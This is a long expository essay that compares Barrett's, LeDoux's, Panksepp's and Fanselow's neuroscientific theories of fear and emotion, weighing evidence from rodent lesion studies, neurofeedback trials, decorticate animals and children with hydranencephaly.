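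If instances of fear have no essence, they need not all share a circuit. Barrett and Lida support this with studies of rodents. When a threat is uncertain, a rodent avoids the place where it met the threat if it can move around freely, and freezes if it can't. When the threat is certain and there is no escape, the animal kicks bedding at the threat, or jumps on it and bites. Researchers label all of these behaviours "fear", but they depend on different circuits. Even defensive attack depends on more than one, since rats use one circuit against a cat and another against a dominant rat.

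These findings are awkward for Panksepp, whose FEAR system covers both freezing and flight. He could reply that the circuits share some parts, such as the PAG, and produce one feeling, though he would have to show that the feeling is the same. But the findings do little to weaken the broader idea of innate emotional circuits. A rat with one circuit for cats and another for rival rats may well have inherited both. If so, it has more specialised innate circuits than Panksepp described, and he was wrong to give them all one name.

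Barrett also argues from degeneracy, the biological term for different structures doing the same job. Two different groups of neurons might produce the same kind of fear on different days. Barrett and Lida point out that when researchers knock out a gene, up to 30 percent of the animals may still develop the trait that the gene normally supports. They think natural selection favours such arrangements because the arrangements keep working after damage. This seems right, but specialised structures can have backups. People can live with one kidney, for example, and kidneys are specialised organs. Degeneracy shows that fear could exist without a dedicated circuit, but only experiments on particular circuits can show whether it does.

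Barrett's theory is also hard to test. Barrett and Lida ask how much variation a typological theory can accommodate before it must be rejected. The same question applies to their own theory, because they hold that it is consistent with the existing evidence, including findings that seem to favour their opponents. The theory predicts variation but also allows for similarity when situations are similar, so it is hard, though not impossible, to find evidence against it. For example, researchers might vary the threat, the surroundings and the species, and find that the same small group of cells was necessary for every defensive response. Barrett's theory would not strictly rule out this result, but it gives no reason to expect it, whereas Panksepp's does.

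### What an infant inherits

People sometimes summarise Barrett's view as the claim that nothing about emotion is innate. In fact she accepts a good deal:

- The brain regulates the body from the start, and this regulation serves survival and reproduction.
- Affect comes with that regulation. An infant can feel good or bad, and worked up or calm, without having learned a concept.
- Some behaviours have inherited circuits, such as freezing and vomiting.
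- The brain can form categories. Barrett and Lida attribute some version of this ability to all animals, even to bacteria, and a much more abstract version to humans.

They are cautious about how large the inherited pieces of behaviour are. They argue that an observer who describes an animal as running is grouping together brief patterns of muscle activity that are "perhaps innate" and that the animal combines to suit the situation. On this view, an animal inherits many of the parts of an escape but not necessarily the whole sequence.

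Affect is also much less specific than Panksepp's raw feelings. Barrett regards pleasantness and activation as features of all conscious experience, including thoughts and memories, so they cannot by themselves distinguish fear from grief. A young rat might feel very bad both when it is separated from its mother and when it smells a cat, but the theory includes no inherited difference between PANIC/GRIEF and FEAR as feelings. Van Heijst and colleagues describe some evidence that other primates share the mechanisms for affect. When macaques watched videos that changed from negative to positive, the part of their nervous system that prepares the body for exertion became less active, as it does in people. This is compatible with Barrett's view, but it would also be expected if the monkeys had several distinct emotions.

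Barrett denies that the genome specifies emotion categories themselves or gives emotional meaning to any facial movement, change in heart rate or pattern of neural firing. In her theory, children learn these categories from the people around them. A child learns what "fearful" covers, for example, by hearing her parents use the word. Barrett and Lida call this cultural inheritance and consider it part of human evolution, since a species that passes on knowledge by teaching has less need to encode it in genes.

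This account has some support, but less than the theory needs. Barrett and Lida cite experiments in which children learned a new meaning for a facial movement in as little as 12 minutes. This shows that such meanings are easy to learn, which is also compatible with a theory of innate emotions. Van Heijst and colleagues knew of no study that had tested Barrett's theory in infants. They also describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Giving them the names as feedback did not help. But adults already have many emotion concepts to build on, so words might matter more to a two-year-old.

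Barrett and Lida apply the theory to animals by imagining a fly that freezes, a rat that runs and a human who gasps. A scientist may say that all three are afraid because they are protecting themselves from a threat. But "protection from a threat" is an abstract similarity that a fly's brain probably can't compute. Barrett and Lida therefore conclude that the fear exists for the scientist but perhaps not for the fly.

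In this argument, Barrett infers an animal's state too quickly from what the animal can represent. Hearts pumped blood for hundreds of millions of years before anybody had the concept of a pump. Freezing can likewise protect a rat whether or not the rat, or anybody watching, thinks of it as protection, because rats that fail to protect themselves leave fewer offspring. Barrett may reserve the word "fear" for animals that can categorise their own states, but that does not settle what the rat's brain is doing, or most of what the rat feels.

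Her theory also needs an innate standard for judging states of the body, though this gets less attention than her criticism of basic emotions. To avoid starving, a brain must do more than predict starvation accurately. It must treat some bodily states as better than others before it has learned anything. Rolls complains in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that Barrett does not base emotion on rewards and punishers, but she does base it on the regulation of energy, which requires such a standard. If an infant's brain inherits that standard and uses it to decide which actions to repeat, it has at least a simple steering system, even though nothing in the system corresponds to FEAR or RAGE.

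### Why the theory is not about the cortex alone

Barrett and Lida describe an emotional episode as an event in the whole brain, although readers often conclude that Barrett thinks emotions happen only in the cortex because she writes so much about concepts. The predictions have to pass through the brainstem to change the heartbeat or move a leg, and signals from the body come back up the same way. The hippocampus and cerebellum help turn detailed signals into summaries and summaries back into detail. On this theory, an episode of fear would be impossible if the structures below the cortex did nothing, since the hiker's heart would not speed up and her legs would not move.

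Barrett rejects the division of the brain into cognitive and emotional parts. She therefore does not think that a "cognitive" cortex interprets the output of an "emotional" subcortex, and she objects to calling her theory cognitive.

The cortex still has a special role. Rolls quotes Barrett's view that three large networks, mostly in the cortex, form the "computational core" of the brain's model of the body in the world. The most abstract summaries, such as threat or reward, form at the front of the brain near the midline. Barrett and Lida suggest that humans can form more abstract summaries than other primates because parts of the human cortex have expanded. A person with severe damage to those areas should therefore lose much of what makes an episode an instance of fear or anger, although affect and some organised behaviour could remain.

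Activity in the PAG during fear does not count against the theory, because Barrett expects it. Showing that electrical stimulation of certain neurons makes an animal flee is not decisive either, since Barrett and Lida argue that a neuron's effect depends on what the rest of the brain is doing, and that stimulating the same neurons can have different emotional results. A better test would be whether activity in one subcortical circuit reliably produces the same specific feeling even when the situation and the person's expectations change.

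### The 2025 exchange

Van Heijst and colleagues proposed that basic emotion theories explain bodily responses while Barrett's theory explains feelings. If this proposal worked, it would end much of the dispute. They arrived at it through four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops, what it is good for and how it evolved. They concluded that basic emotion theories are mainly about how emotions evolved and that Barrett's theory is mainly about what causes feelings. They found the two sides close to agreement on what emotions are good for, since both hold that emotions guide an animal towards actions that help it survive.

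They also drew on cases in which bodily responses and experience diverge, such as LeDoux's example of threatening images that people don't notice. In one experiment, people's facial muscles reacted differently to happy and angry faces they had not noticed. If a response can occur without the matching experience, it seems reasonable to have separate theories of the response and the experience.

Barrett and 15 co-authors rejected this division in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*. They argued that the two approaches rest on incommensurate assumptions, with no common standard for comparing them, and that each needs its own methods of evaluation. Their reasons can be inferred from the mechanism that Barrett and Lida describe.

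In that mechanism, one set of predictions changes the hiker's heartbeat and shapes her experience, so nobody can assign the heartbeat to one theory and the experience to another without splitting Barrett's mechanism. The correction is right about what her theory claims. Van Heijst and colleagues had partly conceded this point by writing that the theory also accounts for physiological states, but they went on to treat those states as building blocks of a feeling.

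The two sides also disagree about the bodily response itself. A basic emotion theorist thinks evolution shaped an organised response to danger, and that this response is fear however the hiker interprets it. Barrett thinks the same changes in the hiker's body could belong to anger or excitement, and that nothing marks them as fear. Even if everybody agreed to use "emotion" for the bodily response, they would still have to find out whether fear has one such response or a great many. Agreeing on a definition also wouldn't settle Barrett's disagreement with Panksepp, who thought there were several distinct raw feelings where she recognises only affect.

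Tinbergen's distinction between questions about evolution and questions about mechanism does not resolve the conflict between the theories either. If evolution gave mammals a circuit for fear, that circuit is among the causes of fear today, so an answer to the first question constrains the answer to the second. The theories' agreement about survival is too general to reconcile them, because almost any theory of what brains are for would hold that they guide animals towards useful actions.

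So Barrett and her co-authors are right that the two theories, taken whole, cannot both be true. Their further claim, that the theories need different methods of evaluation, is much weaker. They have good reason to distrust some common methods, since averaging the brain activity of many frightened people always produces an average pattern, whether or not any one of them shows it. But the remedy, measuring the same person in many situations, would test both theories fairly. A stable pattern for fear would support the typological view, and its absence would support Barrett's. The theories are therefore not incommensurate, because they make opposite predictions about the same measurements. Barrett and Lida themselves ask for methods that can reveal variation "if it is present", which allows that it may not be.

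In their rejoinder, van Heijst and colleagues gave a more promising example of combining the two approaches. In many primate species, including humans, an animal in an aggressive encounter draws back its lips to appease its opponent. A human smile can accompany many feelings, so it is not a reliable sign of happiness, but in this context the movement seems to have kept one function across species. Barrett could accept nearly all of this, because the function depends on the context.

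Similarly, the hiker may have inherited a circuit that makes her jump away from the snake and learned the concept that makes the episode one of fear. Barrett could accept most of this too, but Panksepp would object if someone denied that the circuit produces a feeling of its own.

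## LeDoux's theory of survival circuits and conscious fear

According to LeDoux, the circuit that makes the hiker jump works without consciousness, and her feeling of fear comes from her cortex. He has worked on versions of this idea since the 1970s. For much of that time he also called the inherited circuit "the fear system", so many people assumed he had found the source of fear.

### From "fear system" to "survival circuit"

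In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, LeDoux (2012) proposed the term "survival circuit" for an inherited circuit that deals with a basic challenge, such as escaping danger, finding food, balancing fluids, keeping warm or reproducing. He wanted researchers to ask whether humans have the circuits found in animals, instead of whether animals have human feelings.

Two years later, in *Coming to terms with fear* (2014), LeDoux called the old name a mistake and traced its origin. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer had written that a rat runs because of fear, and he meant the feeling. Many later researchers used the word only for the observable link between a warning signal and a defensive response. LeDoux wrote to several of them, and all four who answered said they had not meant a conscious feeling. One of the four was Michael Fanselow, who later became one of his critics.

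LeDoux proposed using "fear" only for the feeling of being afraid. He suggested calling the pairing of a tone with a shock "threat conditioning", instead of the usual "fear conditioning", and calling the circuit involved a "defensive survival circuit".

The new names reflect LeDoux's claim that threat conditioning can be explained without feelings. The tone weakly excites some cells in the lateral amygdala while the shock strongly excites the same cells. This strengthens the connections that carry the tone signal, and the cells make new proteins that stabilise the change. With this explanation, LeDoux can answer Panksepp's complaint about "reinforcement", at least for this kind of learning.

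LeDoux's defensive survival circuit includes the amygdala, which learns, so the circuit is not purely innate. Anyone looking for a separable steering system would have to divide it further.

LeDoux also thinks that the survival circuit triggers freezing directly, whereas many researchers thought that a threat first puts an animal into a state of fear, which then makes it freeze. Hormones, arousal and signals from the body then build up into what he calls a defensive organismic state. This state develops too slowly to explain the freezing, but it may affect what the animal does next. He leaves open whether it has any effects beyond those of its parts.

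LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, turned the distinction into a "two-system" framework and used it to explain why animal research has produced so few new drugs for anxiety. Researchers commonly test a compound by seeing whether it makes rodents spend more time in bright, open places. A compound that passes may act on the survival circuit without making a patient feel less afraid. This explanation is plausible, but the drug failures are weak evidence for two systems. A rodent's avoidance of open places might also be a poor guide to how anxious people behave, in which case the drugs would disappoint even if one system produced both the behaviour and the feeling.

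### How the cortex makes a feeling of fear

To explain where the feeling of fear comes from, LeDoux drew on the philosophy of consciousness. On a first-order theory, a person consciously sees a snake when her visual cortex processes it in the right way. On a higher-order theory, her brain must also represent that it is in that state. In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, LeDoux and Brown (2017) apply a higher-order theory to emotion. They classify Panksepp as a first-order theorist because he thought that an animal could feel a subcortical state without reflecting on it.

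When a hiker meets a snake, her defensive survival circuit makes her freeze and speeds up her heart. At the same time, her visual cortex forms a representation of the snake, and memory systems in the temporal lobe add what she knows about snakes. The combined representation enters working memory, the short-term store that people use for thinking, but she is not yet conscious of it. She becomes conscious of a dangerous snake only when a network in the prefrontal, parietal and insular cortex forms a further representation of this combined one.

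LeDoux and Brown think that fear requires the representation to also include the hiker herself, drawing on her memories of who she is and how she tends to react. They sum this up as "no self, no emotion". She feels afraid when she is aware that the danger is to her.

Her survival circuit still influences the feeling. It releases chemicals that arouse the whole brain, changes what her senses pick out, and produces bodily changes that she can notice. She also has a learned "fear schema", a store of knowledge about dangers and how people respond to them. Noticing that she has frozen and her heart is racing may be enough to activate the rest of the schema. Other survival circuits can contribute in the same way, as when somebody low on food becomes afraid of starving. LeDoux and Brown also allow for fears, such as the fear of a meaningless life, that may involve no survival circuit.

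LeDoux and Brown's theory has the odd consequences that there can be no unconscious fear and that a person can never be wrong about which emotion she is feeling. The second seems too strong. People sometimes realise after a quarrel that they had been frightened rather than angry, and LeDoux and Brown would have to say the earlier feeling really was anger.

Because they require an emotion to involve a self, part of their dispute with Panksepp is also about the definition of emotion. They accept that an animal could, in principle, be conscious that something dangerous is present. They would not call this an emotion, because they doubt that the animal is aware of itself in the way people are. But a rat that was conscious of a cat and felt terrible would have most of what Panksepp meant by FEAR. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* similarly objects that an emotion needs only an implicit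 sense of self, which other mammals could have. LeDoux does not claim that animals lack feelings. He thinks science can't settle the question, since a rat can't tell us what it feels. The more substantial disagreement is whether a subcortical circuit could produce the terrible feeling without the cortex.

LeDoux and Brown support the higher-order theory with studies of vision. Prefrontal and parietal areas become more active when people report seeing a picture than when they don't, and disrupting those areas impairs awareness of it. Some people with severe damage to the visual cortex have vivid visual hallucinations, which is surprising if rich experience requires rich processing there. The first finding is limited as evidence because noticing and reporting a picture are themselves cognitive tasks that could engage the same areas. The theory also has to explain why one re-representation in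 working memory is unconscious and the next is conscious. LeDoux and Pine call finding that difference in the brain "a significant challenge". A 2026 review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence* asks why consciousness should be a realm of its own, and not simply more cognition, if it is only a matter of representing mental contents again.

LeDoux could be wrong about all of this and still be right that the hiker's jump and her fear have separate causes.

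### Threats that people do not see

One test of the separation between survival circuits and conscious fear uses threatening images that people react to without noticing. In the usual method, backward masking, experimenters show a picture of a snake or spider and immediately cover it with another picture. *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* credits Öhman and Soares with first using this method to produce bodily signs of anxiety in people with phobias. LeDoux cites one study in which participants reported no particular feeling even when told to look for one. People can also learn to react to a picture they have not noticed after experimenters pair it with something unpleasant.

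The review also mentions that people may consciously perceive some of the masked pictures. A more serious problem is that masking weakens the signal. LeDoux acknowledges that people sometimes learn less from masked pictures and attributes this to the degraded input. But a single circuit given degraded input might also produce both a small sweat response and a feeling too faint to report. Masking is therefore fairly good evidence that the body can react without reported fear, but much weaker evidence that the reaction and the feeling come from separate circuits.

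### Training that changes the response but not the reported fear

A better test would change the bodily response to a threat that people can see clearly. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues did this in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (2018) by rewarding people for brain activity they did not know they were producing.

They first scanned 30 people who looked at 3,600 pictures of animals and objects. They then trained a computer program to recognise the pattern of activity that each kind of animal produced in the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that helps distinguish categories of objects. For a participant's feared animal, they trained the program on other people's scans, converted to fit that participant's brain. It recognised the right pattern about 82 percent of the time.

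Seventeen of the participants strongly feared at least two animals. The computer chose one animal as the target and another as a control, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Over five days of training, the participants lay in the scanner and tried to make a disk on a screen grow, using any mental strategy they liked. They earned more money for a bigger disk. The disk grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for the target animal, so a participant might earn money for producing a "spider" pattern while thinking about something else.

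Afterwards, the participants looked at pictures of both animals. Their amygdala and skin responses to the target had fallen moderately (effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.55), while their responses to the control had hardly changed. When asked which animal had been the target, 47 percent guessed correctly, about what chance would produce. The later trial by Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2024), *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, found that their ratings of how afraid they felt did not change.

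That trial repeated the training with people who had diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. It randomly assigned 23 people to one, three or five sessions. The pandemic kept the number below the planned 30, and the main analysis covered 18.

| Measure | Target animal, before → after | Control animal, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala response (18 people) | 0.50 → −0.10 | 0.31 → −0.13 |
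| Rating of fear (17 people) | 3.63 → 3.87 | 4.20 → 4.28 |

(The amygdala figures are relative to the response to an animal that the participant did not fear.)

The experimenters predicted that the amygdala response would fall and that the ratings would not, and both predictions held. The ratings rose slightly, and even with only 17 participants, the confidence interval largely rules out a fall of more than about a tenth of a point. The amygdala result is less certain, because the response to the control animal also fell, though not significantly, and the two responses were almost identical after training. The target's larger fall partly reflects its higher starting point. The trial also could not confirm the earlier effect on the skin, because the participants showed no clear skin response to the feared animals even before training.

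The pictures may also not have been frightening enough. Someone who has feared spiders for twenty years may rate a photograph based on what she knows about herself, and might notice a change only when she meets a real spider. Cushing and colleagues want future studies to test such encounters.

The results do not fit LeDoux's theory perfectly either. He and Brown predict that damage to a survival circuit will mute fear without eliminating it. If so, a smaller amygdala response should make people at least slightly less afraid, but neither experiment found this. The amygdala's contribution may be small, or the ratings may be too crude to detect it.

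### The case for a single fear system

In *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, Fanselow and Pennington (2018) defend the view that LeDoux abandoned. They propose a "central fear generator" that produces the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling. The amygdala is a major part of it, but not the only one, and the PAG matters more when a threat is very close. The generator drives separate structures further down, which is why damage to the hypothalamus can disrupt an animal's bodily responses while leaving its freezing intact, and damage to the PAG can do the reverse.

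They define fear as the coordinated response and regard what people report as a noisy measure, so they are not defending Panksepp, who started from feelings.

They explain the masking experiments by proposing that a feeling needs a stronger signal from the generator than a sweat response does. They say they know of no evidence for the opposite case, in which somebody feels fear without any bodily response. The fear of a meaningless life, an example LeDoux and Brown give, might qualify, but they do not report measuring bodily responses in anyone who had it.

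The threshold explanation fits the masking results well but the training experiments badly. If feelings need a stronger signal than bodily responses do, then weakening the generator should reduce the feeling first, or at least reduce both together. The training seems to have reduced the bodily response without reducing the feeling. Fanselow and Pennington could reply that the training changed only some of the generator's outputs, but the amygdala is supposed to be a large part of the generator. If a larger trial found the same result, it would be a serious problem for them.

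Both sides also cite the relationship between feelings and bodily responses as evidence. In *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear* (2017), a letter to the journal that had published the framework, Fanselow and Pennington wrote that the two are correlated, and LeDoux and Pine answered that the correlation is poor. *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* reported a correlation of 0.43 between fear ratings and skin responses, so either one accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in the other. Computer programs trained on brain scans could predict each measure, and each program also predicted the other measure better than chance.

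LeDoux says that conscious fear and defensive responses should correlate strongly if one circuit produces both. But two noisy measures of the same system can correlate weakly, and measures of two separate systems will correlate if both systems react to the same threat, such as a snake, so a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with either one circuit or two.

Fanselow and Pennington's best argument is that, even in LeDoux and Brown's theory, the subcortical survival circuit is what makes an experience fear. In that theory, a person can be aware of herself and a pencil without any emotion, but awareness of herself and a snake is different because the survival circuit contributes to it. LeDoux would presumably reply with his 2014 comparison of an emotion to a soup, in which no single ingredient is essential. That reply works for most fears but less well for a fear that involves no survival circuit,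 because LeDoux then has to explain how being afraid of death differs from calmly believing that one will die.

The 2017 exchange was also about the purpose of animal research. Fanselow and Pennington warned that the two-system view would make animal research useless for understanding fear and leave psychiatry dependent on patients' reports. LeDoux and Pine replied that the two systems interact, so changing a patient's behaviour and bodily responses can still change how the patient feels. They also argued that people's reports of a present feeling are at least as reliable as bodily measures. Both sides cited studies of patients with amygdala damage, which have produced conflicting results.

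LeDoux has made a good case that a defensive response is not a reliable sign of fear, but he has not yet shown that the two come from separate systems. The best evidence that they do comes from two small experiments.

### How LeDoux differs from Barrett

*Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* places LeDoux and Barrett in the same "cognitive" camp, because both think emotional experience needs the association areas of the cortex. They also agree that people learn emotion categories in childhood and that nobody should call a rat's freezing circuit a fear circuit, but they disagree about most of what happens before the feeling arises.

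LeDoux thinks the survival circuit can make a hiker jump before her cortex has identified what is on the path, and that she may interpret the jump afterwards. Barrett thinks categorising the situation is part of preparing the jump. Barrett also gives a much smaller role to an inherited system that organises separate actions into a defence.

LeDoux and Barrett also disagree about whether all fears have something in common. LeDoux thinks every instance of fear includes an awareness that one is, or may be, in danger. Barrett would regard this as another attempt to find an essence. Barrett thinks an infant can feel good or bad before it has learned any concepts, whereas LeDoux thinks infants probably react emotionally before they can feel an emotion.

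For the question of a steering system, LeDoux is much closer to Panksepp, because the two disagree mainly about feeling.

### What each theory predicts

LeDoux and Panksepp expect such similar behaviour from animals that switching an animal's cells on or off is a better test of Barrett's theory than of which of the other two is right. Stimulating a human brain is more informative because people can report what they feel. If a person reports fear when a current reaches her amygdala, LeDoux and Brown's explanation is that the current arouses her brain and body, and she interprets the vague distress as fear. That explanation would be hard to maintain if stimulation produced the same specific feeling in every situation. The table gives the result that each theory most naturally predicts, although its supporters could explain away some other results.

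| Method | Panksepp | LeDoux | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the cortex | Organised emotional behaviour and raw feelings survive | Innate defensive behaviour survives, but conscious fear does not | Affect and some organised actions may survive, but most of what makes an episode fear or anger does not |
| Stimulating particular cells in animals | The cells of one system produce a coherent behaviour and a state that the animal seeks or avoids | The cells of a survival circuit produce defence and learning, which reveal nothing certain about feeling | The effect of the same cells varies with the situation and with activity elsewhere in the brain |
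| Stimulating the human brain | Subcortical sites produce specific feelings that match the behaviour | Subcortical sites produce arousal or vague distress, which the person interprets | Subcortical sites may change affect, but the emotion varies with context and expectation |
| Brain imaging | Each primary feeling involves its own subcortical network, with some shared parts | The amygdala responds to threats even when people are unaware of them, while prefrontal and parietal activity accompanies conscious fear | No single pattern appears in every instance of fear, even within one person |

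## Animals and children without a cortex

The three theories disagree about how much emotional behaviour survives the loss of the cortex and whether any feeling does. Physiologists began testing this on cats and dogs in the nineteenth century. Later researchers studied rodents that grew up without a neocortex and children who lost most of their cortex before birth.

The word "decorticate" describes both animals whose entire cerebral hemispheres were removed, including the striatum and amygdala, and animals that lost only the neocortex. An animal that keeps its striatum and amygdala still has much of the tissue it uses to learn, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of what innate circuits can do by themselves.

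### Sham rage in cats

In the 1920s the physiologist Walter Cannon and his colleague S. W. Britton removed the cortex from cats but left almost all of the grey matter at the base of the brain. Cannon reported in a 1928 lecture, *The Mechanism of Emotional Disturbance of Bodily Functions*, that when the ether wore off, the restrained cats lashed their tails, arched their backs, clawed, snarled and tried to bite. Their hearts raced, and their blood sugar rose to as much as five times its normal level. Cannon called this display "sham rage", and it could last two or three hours.

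Philip Bard then removed more of the brain to find out which parts the display needed. The display continued after he removed both hemispheres, the striatum and the front half of the diencephalon, the region that contains the thalamus and hypothalamus. It stopped when he also removed the back half. Further tests showed that the essential tissue was low in that back half, and a Columbia University lecture identifies it as the posterior hypothalamus. Removing the hemispheres also removed the amygdala, so the display did not depend on the cortex or on two of the main learning structures below it, the striatum and amygdala.

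In 1904 Woodworth and Sherrington cut through the brainstem of cats at the midbrain, which disconnected the hypothalamus as well as the cortex. Cannon (1927), in *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, noted that these cats still showed many bodily signs of great excitement, but only when experimenters strongly stimulated a sensory nerve. This fits the later lesion experiments in which the PAG could organise an attack without the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus seems to let an ordinary provocation, such as restraint, trigger the attack.

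Sham rage differs from a normal cat's rage in ways that weaken it as evidence. According to the Columbia lecture, harmless stimuli provoked it, it subsided quickly when they stopped, and it had no target. Some animals bit themselves. Cannon's cats raged for hours, possibly because they were still restrained. Sham rage therefore seems to fail Panksepp's requirement that an emotional system's activity can outlast its trigger. But it was much more than a twitch, since the cat's posture, claws, heart and blood sugar all changed together in a way that would help it fight.

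Woodworth and Sherrington doubted that their cats felt anything. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, quotes their view that "had the brain been present the feeling would have occurred". Cannon thought the region around the thalamus gives an emotion its particular quality by sending signals up to the cortex, but that only the cortex is conscious, a view close to LeDoux's. Cannon also described patients who sob, laugh or fight in the early stage of ether anaesthesia and later say they were unaware of what happened. But they may have felt something at the time and forgotten it.

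The word "sham" should not carry much weight either. Panksepp says that the physiologist Walter Hess, who produced similar attacks by stimulating the hypothalamus in cats, used the term because he feared that behaviourists would otherwise marginalise his work.

### Rodents that grow up without a neocortex

Cannon's cats had only just come out of surgery, and rats that have time to recover do much better. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews experiments in which decorticate rats climbed, groomed, swam, ate and defended themselves. Both sexes could mate with normal partners, although they left out some parts of the usual sequence and performed others abnormally. Females that had lost their cortex soon after birth were imperfect mothers but could raise pups to maturity. Decorticate rats performed as readily as normal ones on a number of learning tests. Only an experienced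 observer could pick them out by their posture and movement.

In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) removed the cortex from newborn rats and studied their rough-and-tumble play as juveniles. In this kind of play, one rat often pins another on its back. Pairs of decorticate rats pinned each other about half as often as normal pairs did, and for less time. But they were as active as normal rats overall, and the experimenters found no difference in how they invited play. When a decorticate rat played with a normal one, the two pinned each other equally often.

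Panksepp and colleagues concluded that the motivation to play was essentially intact, and that changes in movement and a weaker sense of touch could explain why the rats pinned each other less. Their other experiments support the touch explanation. Removing only the parietal cortex, which processes touch, reduced pinning by 65 percent but hardly changed how often the rats touched each other's backs. Numbing the back reduced pinning in normal rats and eliminated it in rats without parietal cortex.

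This makes pinning a poor guide to where the play circuit is. In *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, Siviy and Panksepp tested 54 young rats and found that damage to the parafascicular thalamus, a main part of Panksepp's PLAY system, reduced pinning by 73 percent. Pinning alone would make the parietal cortex seem almost as important to play as the parafascicular thalamus. The measures of invitation and general activity are better evidence that the urge to play does not depend on the neocortex.

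*Species-typical behavior of hamsters deprived from birth of the neocortex* (Murphy, MacLean and Hamilton, 1981) reports that hamsters without a neocortex developed normally and showed the usual behaviour of their species. Hamsters that also lost the cingulate cortex (a strip along the midline) and part of the hippocampus beneath it did not develop play, and their maternal behaviour suffered. This suggests that parts of the cortex outside the neocortex may matter more for these behaviours, and that play may need some cortex even if it can survive without the neocortex.

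White describes a class in which Panksepp asked sixteen graduate students to watch pairs of rats for thirty minutes and identify the one without a cortex. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had undergone a sham operation. Twelve students chose the wrong rat, which White takes as evidence of how much emotional behaviour survives. But if the rats had looked alike and each student had guessed independently, about eight students should have been wrong, and the chance of twelve or more being wrong was only about 4 percent. Those who chose wrongly said the decorticate rat seemed more engaged and exploratory. The rats therefore probably did behave differently, and the students mistook an effect of the damage for a sign of health.

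Panksepp wrote in 2011 that all the primary emotional urges "remain intact" after early loss of the neocortex. The evidence for PLAY is fairly good, at least in rats. "Intact" is too strong for mating and maternal care, because parts of the behaviour were missing or abnormal, and nobody can observe the urge separately. Decorticate rats also still have other structures that learn, and Merker acknowledges that some of what they do depends on the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. Removing the neocortex therefore shows that it is not necessary for the behaviour that remains, but does not isolate a steering system from all of the brain's learning tissue. Bard's operation came much closer to doing that.

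### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a stroke or other injury before birth destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* lists the midbrain, thalamus, basal ganglia, brainstem and cerebellum among the parts that usually survive. Some cortex often survives too. Merker describes remnants at the back and underside of the hemispheres, and along the midline as far forward as the medial frontal cortex, though this tissue may be scarred or disconnected.

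Most children with hydranencephaly die before birth, and survivors usually have poor vision, stiff limbs and delayed cognitive development, according to the clinical review *Hydranencephaly*. Doctors have often classed survivors as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children at home and judged all four conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination.

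Merker joined an internet group for the children's families and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In 2004 he spent a week with five families on a trip to Disney World and filmed for four hours. The children, aged ten months to five years, smiled and laughed, arched their backs and cried when something displeased them, and preferred some toys and tunes to others. Merker writes that a familiar adult playing with a child could take the child from smiling to giggling to great excitement.

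Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, followed this with a survey of 108 caregivers recruited mainly through the same kind of support group. The table shows some of their answers. Between 87 and 95 caregivers answered each question.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does your child feel pain? | 96% |
| Can your child hear? | 93% |
| Does your child smile? | 89% |
| Does your child recognise certain voices? | 88% |
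| Does your child show fear or dislike? | 67% |
| Does your child get mad or have tantrums? | 41% |
| Does your child anticipate events? | 37% |
| Can your child see? | 31% (a further 39% said "sometimes") |
| Can you build up play so that your child gets more and more excited? | 31% |
| Can your child activate switches purposefully? | 31% |
| Does your child reach for objects? | 26% |

Caregivers in the survey reported more modest abilities than Merker described in his account of the trip. Fewer than a third of them could build up the kind of game he described, so the five children he met may have been more capable than most. The answers also suggest that the children react to events much more than they initiate actions. Their severe motor disabilities could explain part of this, because a child who wants a toy may be unable to reach for it.

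### Surviving cortex, early damage and hopeful observers

Surviving patches of cortex might explain some of what children with hydranencephaly do. Aleman and Merker argue against this by comparing sight and hearing. Visual cortex often survives in part and auditory cortex hardly ever does, yet the children usually hear well and see badly. This is good evidence that they can hear without auditory cortex. Their poor vision is less informative, because hydranencephaly often damages the optic nerve, which would impair sight even if the visual cortex worked.

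The comparison also leaves out the midline cortex, which matters more for emotion. Barrett's theory places the brain's most abstract summaries, such as "threat", near the midline at the front, and the hamsters needed midline tissue to play. The survey had no brain scans to show whether children with more of this tissue did better.

A single case from 1926 rules out leftover cortex as the source of a child's smile. The neurologist Eduard Gamper filmed a girl who smiled as other children do, and after her death he found no neural tissue above her thalamus, which was itself not functional. But the families describe much more than smiling, and the case does not show that a child in her condition could recognise a voice or enjoy a game.

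A brain that loses its cortex before birth might develop new connections and use its brainstem in unusual ways. Merker sees no need for this explanation, because he would expect the children's behaviour from what is known about decorticate animals and the anatomy of the brainstem. But he notes that adults who suffer massive damage to both sides of the cortex typically become vegetative, which he attributes partly to disruption of brainstem mechanisms that normally receive signals from the cortex. If he is right, a brainstem that developed with a cortex depends on it in a way that the children's brainstems do not, so the children are a poor model of how an ordinary brainstem works even if their brains were not specially rewired.

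People are also quick to see feelings in faces and cries. In *Jaak Panksepp*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett objects to Panksepp's habit of inviting audiences to see emotional circuits at work in photographs of growling dogs and hissing cats. Parents have even more reason to see feelings in their own child.

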